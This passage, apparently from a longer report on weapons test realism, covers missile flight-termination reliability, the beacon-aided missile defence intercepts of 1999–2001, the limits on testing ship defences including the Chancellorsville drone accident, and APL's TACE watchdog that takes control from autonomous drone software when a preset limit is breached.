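Replacing a missile's warhead with electronics leaves the arming device and the explosive untested, as a torpedo's practice head does. Engineers can still check that the fuze sends a firing signal at the right moment, and telemetry gives them far more information about the approach than the Mark 14's testers had.

The unit also changes the missile's mass and balance. Engineers can add ballast to match the live missile's weight and centre of gravity, but it is harder to match how the weight is spread along the body and how the body bends and vibrates. An autopilot tuned for one missile may therefore steer the other slightly differently. Engineers can usually determine how much this matters from ground measurements, so it is one of the easier parts of the configuration gap to assess.

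Radio interference is harder to assess because it can act in both directions. RCC 319 protects the termination system from emissions by the rest of the vehicle, but the missile's engineers have to make sure that the added transmitter does not disturb the weapon. This is an obvious check for a missile like HARM, whose seeker detects radar signals, because the transmitter operates inside the body throughout the flight.

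The termination system may also limit how much jamming a test can include. Range staff are unlikely to allow jamming that could block the destruct command. An autonomous termination unit has no command link to block, but it usually depends on satellite navigation. If testers jam satellite signals to find out whether the missile can navigate without them, they may also cut off one of the unit's two tracking sources. They would then have to add another source that does not rely on satellites, get a special exemption, or leave out the jamming.

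A command link also requires the missile to stay within reach of a transmitter. A long-range missile can fly loops near the test range, which may test its engine for the full duration but does not test navigation along a route of hundreds of kilometres. An autonomous destruct unit needs no link, but the missile still has to stay within a set boundary.

The largest loss of information comes after termination. Suppose a missile loses its target and turns towards the edge of the range to search for it. The officer ends the flight, and nobody learns whether the missile would have found the target again, attacked something else or flown on until its fuel ran out. The result is censored, as it is when a torpedo run stops short of a submarine, except that the missile is stopped for straying rather than for coming close to its target. Leaving terminated flights out of the statistics removes the flights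 in which the weapon behaved worst, but counting them all as failures includes any that ended because the range lost its own signal. Analysts need to record the reason for each termination and treat flights ended because of the weapon's behaviour separately from those ended because of a lost range signal.

In combat, an AMRAAM can receive target updates from the aircraft that fired it and continue with its own radar when they stop. Testers can cut off these updates and watch what the missile does. They can't do the same with the range's termination link if the missile carries a fail-safe receiver, because the missile would destroy itself.

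### What it takes to show 0.999

The Range Commanders Council requires a termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. This means the system should fail no more than once in a thousand uses, and a less reliable system should have at most a one-in-twenty chance of producing evidence as strong.

Suppose engineers tried to show this by trials alone. If a system works with probability 0.999, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance must be no more than 0.05, so

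*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = (−2.9957) / (−0.0010005) ≈ 2,994.2

They would need 2,995 trials without a single failure. One failure would raise the number to about 4,740.

Nobody runs that many trials of a complete system. Under RCC 319, a programme meets the requirement by following the standard's design rules, testing the components and checking the whole system before flight. An American space launch rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure and also relied on analysis using a statistically valid reliability model.

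Redundancy makes the figure easier to reach. If two independent units can each terminate the flight, each needs a reliability of only about 0.968, because the chance that both fail is about 0.032 × 0.032, or one in a thousand. Engineers could show that reliability with 94 flawless trials. But this works only if no single event can disable both units, which is why RCC 319 prohibits single points of failure and calls for as much physical separation as possible. The standard allows exceptions for small tactical missiles, which have little room for separation.

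Missiles are test-fired far fewer times. Arms Control Today's *Anti-Missile System Destroys ICBM Target* counts 18 intercept tests of the American homeland missile defence system up to May 2017, of which ten succeeded. Even if all 18 had succeeded, they would have supported a reliability of only 0.85 at the same confidence. The 77 Mk 54 torpedoes in the operational test that ended in 2014 would have supported 0.96 if every one had worked. Firing anything close to 2,995 interceptors would be too expensive. DOT&E's *National Missile Defense (NMD)*, from its report for fiscal 2000, gives a price of $18 million per interceptor. At that price, 2,995 would cost about $54 billion, more than the $48.8 billion then estimated as the lifetime cost of the largest planned version of the whole system.

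So the evidence that a range can destroy a missile is usually much better than the evidence that the missile works. This is partly because the termination system only has to respond to a few known signals, and engineers can test its components on a bench as often as they like. A weapon has to work against targets and in conditions that its designers may not have foreseen, so even 2,995 successes against one target would be weak evidence that it works against another.

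The figure also covers only whether the system works when the range needs it, not how often it acts by mistake. RCC 319 allows some single faults that could end a flight unnecessarily, as long as nobody is endangered and the programme formally accepts the risk of losing the test. Anyone interpreting a terminated flight therefore cannot assume that the range equipment is a thousand times less likely to be at fault than the missile.

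### A beacon in place of a radar

The American national missile defence system was meant to stop a small number of long-range missiles. An interceptor rocket carries a kill vehicle above the atmosphere, where it finds the enemy warhead with infrared sensors and destroys it by colliding with it. The kill vehicle contains no explosive, so testers had no warhead to replace, but they did change the information the system received.

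In the tests, a rocket from Vandenberg in California carried a mock warhead towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands 7,500 kilometres away, and an interceptor went up from Kwajalein to meet it. The system was supposed to launch the interceptor using data from ground radars. One of these was to be an X-band radar on the Alaskan island of Shemya, precise enough to tell a warhead from other objects. *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology*, reprinted by the Arms Control Association, shows that the government was still deciding whether to begin preparing the site. A prototype X-band radar stood on Kwajalein, but the target came within its view only late in the flight. An early-warning radar in California could follow the target from the start, but it tracked the warhead and the objects around it as a single cluster, and the control software could not yet use that kind of track.

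The programme filled the gap with equipment on the mock warhead. *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program* (Gronlund, Wright and Young, 2001) reports that controllers relied mainly on a GPS receiver on the warhead for the first two intercept attempts, in October 1999 and January 2000. For the next two, in July 2000 and July 2001, they relied on a C-band beacon, which a radar in Hawaii could track. Such beacons are ordinary range equipment, and RCC 319 mentions them as a tracking source for range safety, but in these tests the beacon's data also went into the system under test.

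The control system used the beacon data to calculate when and where to launch the interceptor, and to direct the Kwajalein radar to the right part of the sky. The kill vehicle did not home on the beacon, but because the beacon was on the warhead, the system had in effect picked out the warhead from the surrounding objects before the interceptor left the ground. In July 2001 the predicted intercept point was apparently within 400 metres of the actual one.

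CSIS's *Ground-based Interceptor Development* differs in stating that the decoys also carried transponders. Controllers who knew which signal came from the warhead would still have had the same advantage.

### The last two minutes

The July 2001 test is the best documented of the four. A person authorised the interception less than five minutes after the target's launch, and the defence system then operated autonomously. The interceptor took off 21 minutes 34 seconds after the target, using the track from Hawaii. The kill vehicle separated, checked its orientation against the stars and received two updates from the Kwajalein radar, the second at 27 minutes 30 seconds.

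After that, for the last 132 seconds before impact, the kill vehicle detected the objects, chose which one to hit and did the final steering without outside help. Its infrared sensors picked up the group of objects at 28:08, about 700 kilometres away. At 29:11 it identified the mock warhead, and 31 seconds later it hit.

The beacon had made that work easier, though. At 700 kilometres, a sensor with a one-degree field of view covers a patch about 12 kilometres wide, so an error of 400 metres left little doubt about where to point it. The kill vehicle also had little steering to do, since correcting that error in the 94 seconds after detection would require a sideways speed of only about 4 metres per second. If the system had aimed at the middle of a large cluster and the warhead had been 10 kilometres from that point, the kill vehicle would have needed about 106 metres per second. Radar updates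 on the way could have reduced the difference, but Gronlund and colleagues are right that the test demanded much less manoeuvring than a real attack might.

The choice of object was easy for other reasons. The target rocket released only a mock warhead and a round balloon, which looked much brighter than the warhead to the infrared sensors, and the rocket stage stayed nearby. The programme had loaded each object's expected appearance into the system beforehand. When the balloon failed to inflate properly in July 2000, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the head of the programme, said, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The interceptor then failed for an unrelated reason, so the test did not show how serious the problem was.

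The balloon in the October 1999 test was supposed to make interception harder, but it probably made it easier and may have prevented a miss. The kill vehicle was pointing in the wrong direction and at first could not find the target. It then detected the bright balloon, steered towards it, and found the warhead nearby. Gronlund and colleagues cite DOT&E's judgment that the kill vehicle would probably have found the rocket stage, and then the warhead, without the balloon. Mostly Missile Defense (2013) quotes DOT&E as calling it "uncertain" whether the kill vehicle could have hit the warhead without the balloon. Both statements can be true, because the kill vehicle might have found the warhead too late to hit it.

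In the July 2000 failure, by contrast, test equipment caused a fault that the planned system might not have had. The kill vehicle never separated from its booster, a modified Minuteman rocket that CSIS notes would not have been part of a deployed system. The failure therefore provided little evidence about the planned interceptor, though people responsible for a weapon have an interest in drawing that conclusion. After a Trident missile failed in 2024, the British government similarly described the fault as specific to the event.

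### Which limits came from the range

All four tests used the same flight paths and the same planned intercept point, about 700 kilometres from Kwajalein and 230 kilometres up. The United States launched interceptors at long-range targets only from Kwajalein. Gronlund and colleagues report that planners apparently chose the altitude to limit the spread of debris on the ground and in space. An operational system would have to work at altitudes above 1,000 kilometres, and the programme also wanted it to work as low as 130 kilometres. Safety also ruled out test launches from Fort Greely in Alaska, where the government planned to put interceptors.

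The collisions were slow for a different reason. The planned booster was late, so the programme was using a slower two-stage substitute. The kill vehicle and warhead approached each other at 7.4 kilometres per second. In a real attack the speed could be nearly twice as high, leaving about half the time for the final steering. Gronlund and colleagues thought a faster substitute was possible, and pointed out that the target already flew on a three-stage rocket.

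The launch times are also hard to explain by safety. The first seven interceptors all took off between 2:22 and 4:39 in the afternoon, according to the table in Lewis and Grego's *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (2021). For the first four, the sun was behind the kill vehicle and lit up the objects ahead of it. Those objects would have looked different in infrared at night.

### The argument over the beacon

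After the July 2001 test succeeded, Senator Trent Lott said that the system worked and had hit "a bullet with a bullet". An article in Salon called the same test rigged. Both claims went further than the evidence. The kill vehicle had found and hit an object in space without a signal to home on, but its launch was based on information that no enemy would supply.

The programme's managers made narrower claims. They said they needed the beacon because no X-band radar stood in the right place. It also gave them a backup if a radar failed and an accurate record of the warhead's path to compare with the system's own estimates. They expected to stop using it within about a year, once the software could handle the cluster track from California. Major General Willie Nance, who ran the ground-based part of the programme, said the tests were mainly meant to show that a kill vehicle could hit its target,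 not to be demanding tests of telling warheads from decoys. Kadish had told the Senate in June 2000 that the work was "difficult and challenging" but not "impossible or infeasible" (Washington File, *General Kadish's Senate Testimony on National Missile Defense*, 2000).

Gronlund and colleagues worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed early deployment. They accepted that precise beacon data might be appropriate at such an early stage. Later in the paper, however, they argued that the unrealistic conditions of the final approach, including the precise data, were unjustified even then, because such tests could not show a hit under realistic conditions.

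They also asked why the July 2001 launch used the beacon when the Kwajalein radar had been tracking the mock warhead for more than three minutes before the interceptor took off. The lack of a suitable radar does not fully explain this. They suggested that the launch plan may have had to be ready too early to use the radar's data, or that the programme did not trust the radar. The second possibility would matter more, because the beacon would then have been compensating for a weakness in part of the system under test.

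The programme's explanation is reasonable for a development test, in which engineers want to try one part before the others are ready. The same test can't justify deploying the whole system, because the beacon replaced a part that has to work in war. In August 2000, a report by Philip Coyle, then DOT&E's director, predicted that significant delays would probably force the Pentagon to restructure the programme, and it informed President Clinton's decision that September not to authorise deployment, according to Boese's *Congress Releases Pentagon Report Criticizing Clinton NMD*. Coyle made 50 recommendations about testing. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004), a report by congressional auditors, found that the programme was addressing most of them while it prepared to field the system in September 2004.

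### The limits today

By May 2017, several sensors were supplying the data to intercept a target comparable to an intercontinental missile, the programme's first such target. Officials called the scenario very realistic, but experts told the Los Angeles Times that it did not replicate combat.

DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, from its report for fiscal 2025, says the homeland system has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures, if all its sensors support it. It also says the Missile Defense Agency, which now runs the programme, often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to be operationally realistic. The homeland system made no live interception that year. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and passed on the data, and the system then simulated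 the interception.

Range limits are still part of the problem. DOT&E calls for more long-range flight corridors and more mobile equipment to collect data. In December 2024 it rejected the agency's test plan because there were not enough resources for future flights. The agency has since received full funding to replace one of its main test ships and partial funding for a second, and expects the new ships to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031.

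Shorter-range defences now also have evidence from combat. American ships and ground batteries have fired at Iranian missiles aimed at Israel, and DOT&E considers the agency's analysis of real engagements highly valuable. Those interceptors flew as fielded, against targets that carried no beacon to help the defenders. But nobody controlled the conditions, and evaluators do not always get the data. For example, DOT&E has no access to the Army's data on how Patriot missiles have performed in Ukraine. The homeland system has no combat record, because nobody has fired a long-range missile at the United States.

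## Ship defences that could not be tested at close range

A warship may have less than half a minute to stop an incoming missile. Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the sea, and the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. A radar can first see such a missile from roughly

4.1 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres

where *h* is the height of the radar and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar at 15 metres and a missile at 5, the distance is about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 2.7 times the speed of sound (Mach 2.7) covers it in 27 seconds.

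Navies therefore build ship defences that can act without waiting for a person. In its automatic modes, the Aegis combat system on American cruisers and destroyers can detect an incoming missile, select it as a target and fire interceptors at it. The Phalanx, a short-range gun with its own radar, can do the same by itself. A ship with such a mode switched on counts as an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09. The directive requires senior review of many autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

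Range staff can leave most of a ship's defence system as it is, because the ship can carry its normal equipment and fire live interceptors. They have to change the attack instead, because a target that got past the defences would hit a crewed ship.

### What the distance removes

The Navy tests the defences by flying drones and missiles towards the ship to imitate enemy weapons. According to DOT&E's report for fiscal 2015, subsonic targets had to stay about 1.5 nautical miles from a crewed ship and supersonic targets about 5. They also had to fly a course offset to one side of the ship rather than directly at it. The limits were needed partly because pieces of a target destroyed at close range can still hit the ship.

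The BQM-74E, a common subsonic target drone, reaches 515 knots at sea level. At that speed, the stand-off distance removes

1.5 ÷ 515 × 3,600 ≈ 10.5 seconds

from the end of the attack. The Navy's fastest aerial targets in California fly at Mach 2.7, according to the Department of War. At sea level that is about 919 metres per second, so a target would take 10.1 seconds to cover the last 5 nautical miles. The limits therefore remove about ten seconds in either case. For the faster missile, this is more than a third of the time between its first appearance on radar and its impact. The real loss is slightly greater, because a target has to begin its turn before it reaches the limit.

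The ship depends most on its automatic functions during those ten seconds. If the first interceptor has missed, the system has to detect the miss and decide whether there is time for another shot or whether to leave the missile to the gun. Several missiles may arrive together, amid debris from an earlier interception. A person can hardly follow this, let alone approve each shot. When a test target turns away, the result is censored before any of this can happen.

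The offset changes the geometry of the run. A target on course to pass 1 nautical mile to one side of the ship points 11.5 degrees away from it at a range of 5 nautical miles, and 30 degrees away at 2. The interceptor has to meet a crossing target instead of one coming straight at it, and the radar sees more of the target's flank. The combat system also has to treat the target as a threat even though its course would take it safely past the ship. DOT&E considered that the offset "unacceptably degrades the operational realism of the test".

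The Navy's requirements for one Aegis upgrade, Advanced Capability Build 16, listed nine scenarios of attack by anti-ship missiles. The safety rules prohibited testing eight of them on a crewed ship. A year later, DOT&E reported that for the next upgrade, the rules prohibited five of seven scenarios and would severely limit the realism of the other two.

The rules also left DOT&E with very little data on how the Evolved Seasparrow Missile, which Aegis ships use for defence at close range, performed from those ships against supersonic targets. There was data from ships with a different combat system, but on those ships the missile used another guidance mode or worked with other radars.

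### The drone that did not turn

On 16 November 2013 a target drone hit the Aegis cruiser USS Chancellorsville off Point Mugu, a Navy range in southern California. The Aviationist's *Revenge of the Drones* (2013) reported that the ship was undergoing qualification trials of its combat system. The crew was practising tracking and did not plan to fire.

The drone was a BQM-74E, which is 13 feet long, weighs 455 pounds and looks like a small cruise missile. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, the control team ashore flew it directly at the ship and then ordered it to turn away, but the drone kept going. It made a 3-foot hole in the hull and started a fire, and two sailors suffered minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million.

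USNI News (2014) published the Navy's investigation report, and Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a post on a critical blog, quotes it at length. Investigators found that someone had configured the control system incorrectly, which overloaded its network with messages and made it unstable. The team had seen the system fail or behave abnormally several times that day but launched the drone anyway and did not warn the ship.

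The drone struck at 13:14:00, and the test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds later. At the time, DOT&E put the stand-off distance for subsonic targets at about 2 nautical miles. If the drone was due to turn there and was flying at full speed, the ship had 14 seconds between the missed turn and the impact.

The ship's Phalanx gun did give its operator a "recommend fire" alert, so it was evidently in a mode that required permission to fire. Under the ship's procedures, only the commanding officer and two other officers could give that permission. The operator called out the alert in the control room but did not pass it over the internal communications net. The air warfare coordinator, one of those three officers, heard it but did not act.

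The exercise had given the crew reasons to hesitate. Its script had no step for engaging a drone with the gun, or for checking whether a drone was still approaching after its planned turn. On earlier runs, the display had continued to show drones as inbound after they had turned away, which happens when tracking software loses a target and extends its last known course. An inbound track after the planned turn therefore looked normal. Investigators also found that many in the fleet believed shooting a drone within 2 nautical miles would shower the ship with damaging fragments, and recommended analysing the actual risk.

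Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely, and that "false confidence in the system" slowed their reaction. He faulted both the control team and the ship, and took administrative action against the commanding officer and three others. The crew's mistake resembles that of the WIRE satellite's engineers, who saw a real symptom and attributed it to their test equipment. On Chancellorsville, a drone was about to hit the ship, and the crew attributed its behaviour to the peculiarities of the exercise.

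In the accident, a target also flew all the way to a crewed ship, which no test plan would have allowed. The gun's sensors and software recognised the drone as something to shoot at, but the arrangement for human approval failed, in conditions that made approval unusually unlikely. Because the gun never fired, the run could not show whether it would have hit. In wartime the crew might have had the gun in automatic mode, and it would then presumably have fired without anyone's permission.

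DOT&E reported that the accident led to "even more stringent safety constraints". A comparison of its reports suggests that the offset requirement was extended to more targets. In fiscal 2013, an offset of about 1 nautical mile applied only to supersonic targets, so a subsonic drone could still fly directly at a ship. By fiscal 2015, the offset applied to anti-ship missile targets in general. The stand-off distance for subsonic targets, however, fell from about 2 nautical miles to about 1.5. A stand-off distance works only if the drone responds to the command to turn. The offset protects better against this type of accident because a drone on an offset course will miss the ship even if it flies straight on.

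### A remotely controlled destroyer

The Navy tests close-range defences on a ship with nobody aboard. Its Self-Defense Test Ship, the retired destroyer Paul F. Foster, has done this work since 2006. According to Breaking Defense's *Top Tester Tells Navy To Test Carrier, Destroyer Defenses With Real Missiles*, a crew takes the ship to the test area and leaves, and operators take control remotely before the firing begins. Targets can then fly as a real missile would, much closer than the limits for crewed ships allow.

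The test ship allows a test to include the last ten seconds of the target's approach, but it has no crew aboard, so the test leaves out the people who would choose the automatic mode, supervise it and decide whether to override it. This matters little when testing only the automatic mode, which is meant to work without them. But an operational test is supposed to involve typical military users, and the Chancellorsville accident shows how much can depend on what they do with a correct warning. The Navy can test a crew against a target that passes to one side, or the equipment against a target that comes all the way in, but it cannot deliberately test a crew against a target that comes all the way in.

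The test ship also carries only part of a warship's equipment. For each class of ship, engineers install the relevant combat system on the Foster, but according to Breaking Defense, the Foster was not set up for the larger and more complex equipment of the newest Aegis destroyers. Testing the pieces separately would not be enough, because the difficult part is getting them to work together. The old hull also differs from the ships it represents. This matters for jamming and decoys, which confuse a missile about where the ship is and depend partly on how the ship appears to the missile's seeker. According to DOT&E, crewed ships, rather than the test ship, supply the evidence on jamming and decoys, and on engagements farther out.

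### Checking a simulation against live firings

The Navy wants to know the probability that a ship will defeat every missile in a raid, which it calls the Probability of Raid Annihilation. Live firings alone could not measure this, because targets and interceptors are expensive and there are many combinations of missile, direction and weather. If the requirement were 0.9, a ship would have to defeat 29 raids in a row to show with 95% confidence that it met the requirement, by the calculation used earlier for flight termination systems, and that would cover only one type of raid.

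The programme that tests defences on aircraft carriers, amphibious ships and some other classes therefore has three phases, which DOT&E sets out in *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise*. The Navy first fires at targets from the test ship, fitted with the combat system of the class being tested. It then fires from a crewed ship, usually the first of the class. Finally, it simulates many more raids than it could afford to stage.

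Before anyone relies on the simulation, analysts have to compare it with the live firings. They recreate a live event in the simulation, with the same equipment and the same kind of attack, and see whether the results agree. DOT&E treats this comparison as the basis of accreditation, the official decision that a simulation is good enough for a stated use. The Navy and DOT&E adopted the approach in 2005. Even a few close-range firings are valuable under this approach, because analysts use each one to check a model that will produce many other results. If all the live firings took place beyond the stand-off distance, analysts could not use the comparison to tell whether the simulation was right about the last ten seconds.

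Agreement also depends on what the simulation contains. The Navy modelled Aegis with a program called MEDUSA, made by Lockheed Martin, which also makes Aegis. MEDUSA followed the system's specification, so it represented how Aegis was supposed to work and did not run the software that ships use. In 2011, live firings and tracking exercises with a new version of Aegis exposed five software errors. Three contributed to a failed engagement with one type of interceptor, one to a failed engagement with the Evolved Seasparrow, and one to several failures in simulated engagements during tracking exercises. A model of error-free software would probably have missed all five, and would therefore overestimate the ship's defences. The simulation for the amphibious ship USS San Antonio avoided this weakness because its engineers built it around the ship's real combat software.

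Tracking exercises, in which nobody fires anything, revealed some of the five errors, so live testing at close range is not the only way to find faults. The case for it is that some faults may appear only when the system is short of time, a condition that neither a specification model nor a tracking exercise with a distant target will reproduce.

A live firing uses a target drone, so a fair comparison has to simulate the same drone. In the final runs, however, the simulated ship faces models of enemy missiles. The comparison can show that the simulation handles the drone correctly, but the simulation's accuracy against a faster or more agile missile still depends on how well analysts understand that missile. DOT&E notes in *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer*, from its report for fiscal 2024, that the available targets do not fully imitate the most demanding threats.

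### The dispute over an Aegis test ship

The Flight III Arleigh Burke destroyer has an upgraded Aegis system and a new radar, the Air and Missile Defense Radar, now called SPY-6. In 2013 DOT&E rejected the test plans for both the radar and the Aegis upgrade. It wanted the Navy to put both on an uncrewed ship and fire at targets from there, as the Navy already did for other ship classes.

DOT&E estimated that building and operating such a ship would cost about $350 million, and compared this with the price of the destroyers, which its *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer/Air and Missile Defense Radar (AMDR)/Aegis Combat System* put at $45 billion for 22 or more. On those figures, the test ship would cost about a sixth as much as one destroyer. DOT&E also noted that these destroyers would protect other ships, and that the test ship could serve later programmes. An unnamed senior defence official told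 Breaking Defense that earlier firings from the Foster had revealed critical problems, which the Navy would not otherwise have found, in defending against certain threats. The official gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were.

The Navy's side of the argument is less well documented. Breaking Defense attributed the Navy's reluctance to money, since it would have to buy a complete radar and combat system, at a time of tight budgets, for a ship that would never go to war. The Navy also regarded MEDUSA as a high-fidelity simulation, which would make extra live firings seem less necessary. The 2011 software errors are good evidence against relying on that model by itself. But neither those errors nor DOT&E's comparison with the cost of the fleet shows that closing the testing gap was worth $350 million. Even a small fraction of a large budget might have been better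 spent elsewhere.

In December 2014 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered a study of the options. In February 2016 he told the Navy to start buying parts that take a long time to make, and the Navy budgeted for one face of the new radar. That November he ordered it to fund the whole project. The Navy complied at first but then removed all the money for the ship and the targets. In May 2017 the Deputy Secretary ordered the Navy to restore the funding, but it had not done so by the end of that fiscal year.

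DOT&E approved a combined test plan for the destroyer, the radar and the new Aegis version in September 2022. In its entries on the destroyer for fiscal 2024 and on Aegis for fiscal 2025, it no longer asks for an Aegis-equipped test ship. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) describes the Foster as the Navy's only self-defence test ship, and the public version omits which ship classes will use it for their remaining tests. The Navy seems to have held out until DOT&E dropped its demand for a separate Aegis ship, though the approved plan may include some other source of close-range data.

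### Where testing stands in 2026

Operational testing of the Flight III destroyer began in March 2024, and the Navy expects to finish in fiscal 2028. During the dispute, the planned date for the self-defense tests had already slipped from fiscal 2022 to 2024. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, from its fiscal 2025 report, says the Navy is still developing a new simulation for the destroyer's Aegis version and expects to accredit it in fiscal 2028. Until then there is too little data to judge whether the system is effective. By the end of fiscal 2024 the Navy had received one Flight III destroyer, had ten under construction and had ordered 13 more, so it will make most of its decisions to buy the ship before that judgment is possible.

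The three-phase method has advanced further for the Zumwalt, a class of three destroyers with a different combat system. The Navy used the Foster extensively between 2018 and 2020, partly for this class. In December 2024 the Zumwalt programme office finished reviewing the simulation and recommended that the Navy's operational testers accredit it. The testers finished running the simulated raids in May 2025. According to DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer*, DOT&E was still working with them to make sure they used the simulation appropriately. An independent check is more important because the office that recommended accreditation is also responsible for delivering the ship.

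By fiscal 2022 both versions of the Littoral Combat Ship had deployed without an operational test of their defences against anti-ship missiles. Houthi forces have since fired missiles and drones at American warships in the Red Sea. The Navy's testers and DOT&E cite these attacks as a reason for more live testing, because threats are becoming more complex.

The Foster may not last until the current tests are finished. The ship is nearly 50 years old and has not been in dry dock since 2012. GAO's auditors saw corroded steel and aluminium throughout the hull, much of it too weak to weld, and repairers have used composite patches instead. Cleaning one tank with low-pressure water blew a hole in it. The remote-control equipment has had repeated communication errors that left operators without part of the steering. A member of the contractor's crew doubted that the ship could operate safely. An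 official at the centre that runs the ship replied that an upgrade would make the steering controls more stable and that the Navy has procedures for regaining control. The latest repairs ended in May 2025, but maintenance officials thought keeping the ship working until the end of the decade would be a challenge.

Navy acquisition officials told GAO that they have no requirement for a test ship after fiscal 2029. GAO says this is because the Navy expects to complete its existing tests by then and later programmes have not yet set their requirements. The Navy's testers and DOT&E expect to need a test ship into the next decade. They argue that firing at close range from crewed ships remains too dangerous and that simulations must still be checked against live results. In its written response to GAO in September 2025, the Navy agreed that it needs a successor to the Foster, but it had not decided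 how to provide one when GAO published its report in January 2026.

The Navy has a practical reason for the delay. It had identified five older Arleigh Burke destroyers as possible replacements, but in October 2024 the Secretary of the Navy ordered it to keep them in service longer. A senior Navy official still considers destroyers of that type the best choice, even if the Navy has to wait for one. They already carry Aegis, so one chosen for its availability could also meet much of the request for a test ship that DOT&E first made in 2013. It would have the older radar unless the Navy also paid to install the new one.

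## Watchdog software between the autonomy and the autopilot

Range staff can stop a stray missile only by ending its flight. With an uncrewed aircraft that can land and fly again, they can instead take control away from its software, send the aircraft somewhere safe and repeat the test. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US government, built a system for this called TACE, short for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments. APL had been demonstrating autonomous drones for years. *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* (D'Amico and Young, 2018), written by two APL managers, reports that people often asked the laboratory to prove that its software had no fatal flaw. These requests led APL to work out how to test autonomous systems in general.

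### One command, and the data that comes back

Two pieces of software fly such an aircraft. The autopilot keeps it stable and steers it to a given point. The autonomy, as engineers call it, chooses that point. TACE sits between the two.

Suppose the autonomy is searching for a truck and sends out a waypoint (a position to fly to) further east. The waypoint goes first to the watchdog, which in normal flight lets it through to the autopilot. The autopilot turns the aircraft and reports its position, speed and orientation. TACE passes these measurements back to the autonomy, which uses them to choose the next waypoint.

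The watchdog compares the measurements with limits that the test director sets before the flight. According to *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018), the limits can include the edges of the permitted area, no-go zones inside it, a minimum distance from other aircraft and a maximum bank angle. Losing the radio link also counts as a breach. For each limit, the director chooses a response in advance, such as flying to a particular point and circling there.

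Lowman and Van Besien (2017), in *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog*, go through a boundary breach in an experimental version of the software. The permitted area is a rectangle, and the aircraft is *x* metres east and *y* metres north of its centre. About once a second, the watchdog checks whether

|*x*| ≥ *X* or |*y*| ≥ *Y*

where *X* and *Y* are the distances from the centre to the edges. If so, it disconnects the autonomy and switches on its own path planner, which flies the aircraft towards the centre. Once the aircraft is back inside, the watchdog switches off the planner and the aircraft loiters. In a live test, the autonomy regains control when the test director resumes the test. The director can also repeat the scenario, change it slightly or go on to another.

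The watchdog in this example checks the aircraft's position, not the destination the autonomy has chosen. If the autonomy chose a waypoint far outside the range, the watchdog would not intervene until the aircraft reached the limit. Some other systems, including the one on the AI-flown F-16, can adjust commands throughout the flight.

A watchdog can also have faults. During early testing, Lowman and Van Besien's team found a case where none of the conditions in the watchdog's model applied, so nothing was in command and the simulated aircraft drifted. They proposed using mathematical proof to check each new set of limits for such gaps. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, engineers put the watchdog and the autonomy on separate processors so that a malfunction in the autonomy could not disable the watchdog. APL's patent, *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt,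 2016), describes a watchdog unit with navigation equipment and a radio independent of the aircraft's own. A pilot on the ground can also take over through the aircraft's ordinary control link.

### Simulated forces around a real aircraft

TACE also controls what the autonomy perceives, which makes live-virtual-constructive testing possible. Live forces are real people using real equipment, virtual forces are real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive forces are entirely simulated. The live aircraft under test may be searching for a simulated truck.

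Testers do this partly for safety. Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017), in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*, ask whether a test of whether a drone can avoid a student in a hang glider should use an actual student. Testers also do it to reduce cost, since a realistic scenario may need hundreds of vehicles that react to the drone.

A program on the ground, the synthetic forces generator, simulates these vehicles and their decisions. It receives the real aircraft's position by radio and sends back the simulated objects that the aircraft might detect. Onboard software then works out which of these objects the aircraft's sensors would pick up and adds them to the autonomy's data. Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015) explain in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* that safety messages go ahead of everything else on the radio link, so an emergency stop waits for at most one other message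 to finish.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used an extended version of TACE in its CODE programme, which developed drones that could cooperate while an enemy jammed their radios and satellite navigation. In April and May 2017 the programme flew RQ-23 TigerSharks at China Lake in California. The autonomy's commands passed through the simulation software and then through a separate watchdog built for the programme. It let through only permitted types of command and blocked any command to terminate the aircraft.

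Jamming real satellite signals would have endangered the flight, so the team gave the autonomy false positions, with an error that grew over time, and left the autopilot with the true ones. Because the two systems then used different positions, another filter subtracted the artificial error from each of the autonomy's commands. On these flights, the test equipment altered both the autonomy's inputs and its commands, even when nothing had gone wrong.

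### The trials from 2014 to 2019

APL first demonstrated TACE in 2014 and 2015 at Aberdeen, an Army test centre in Maryland, on a small research drone, the Procerus Unicorn. The other live vehicles included a ground vehicle and a radio-controlled rotorcraft, which the team later replaced with a fixed-wing drone. The team designed short scenarios to provoke the autonomy into breaking a limit. In the first phase, these covered permitted and forbidden areas, distance from other vehicles, bank angle and ground controllers' ability to take over at any time. The second phase added more capable simulated forces and a record of what the autonomy did, but APL was still working on ways to record why.

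The Atlantic Test Range, a Navy range also in Maryland, wanted only help keeping its drones inside the corridor they had to fly between two areas of restricted airspace, without installing another processor on board. APL demonstrated TACE there in 2016. This work led to GUARDIAN, whose boundary software ran on the ground and advised the drone's operator. The developers were pleased with its performance on a drone launched from Webster Field, but GUARDIAN did not test whether a watchdog could take control from an autonomy.

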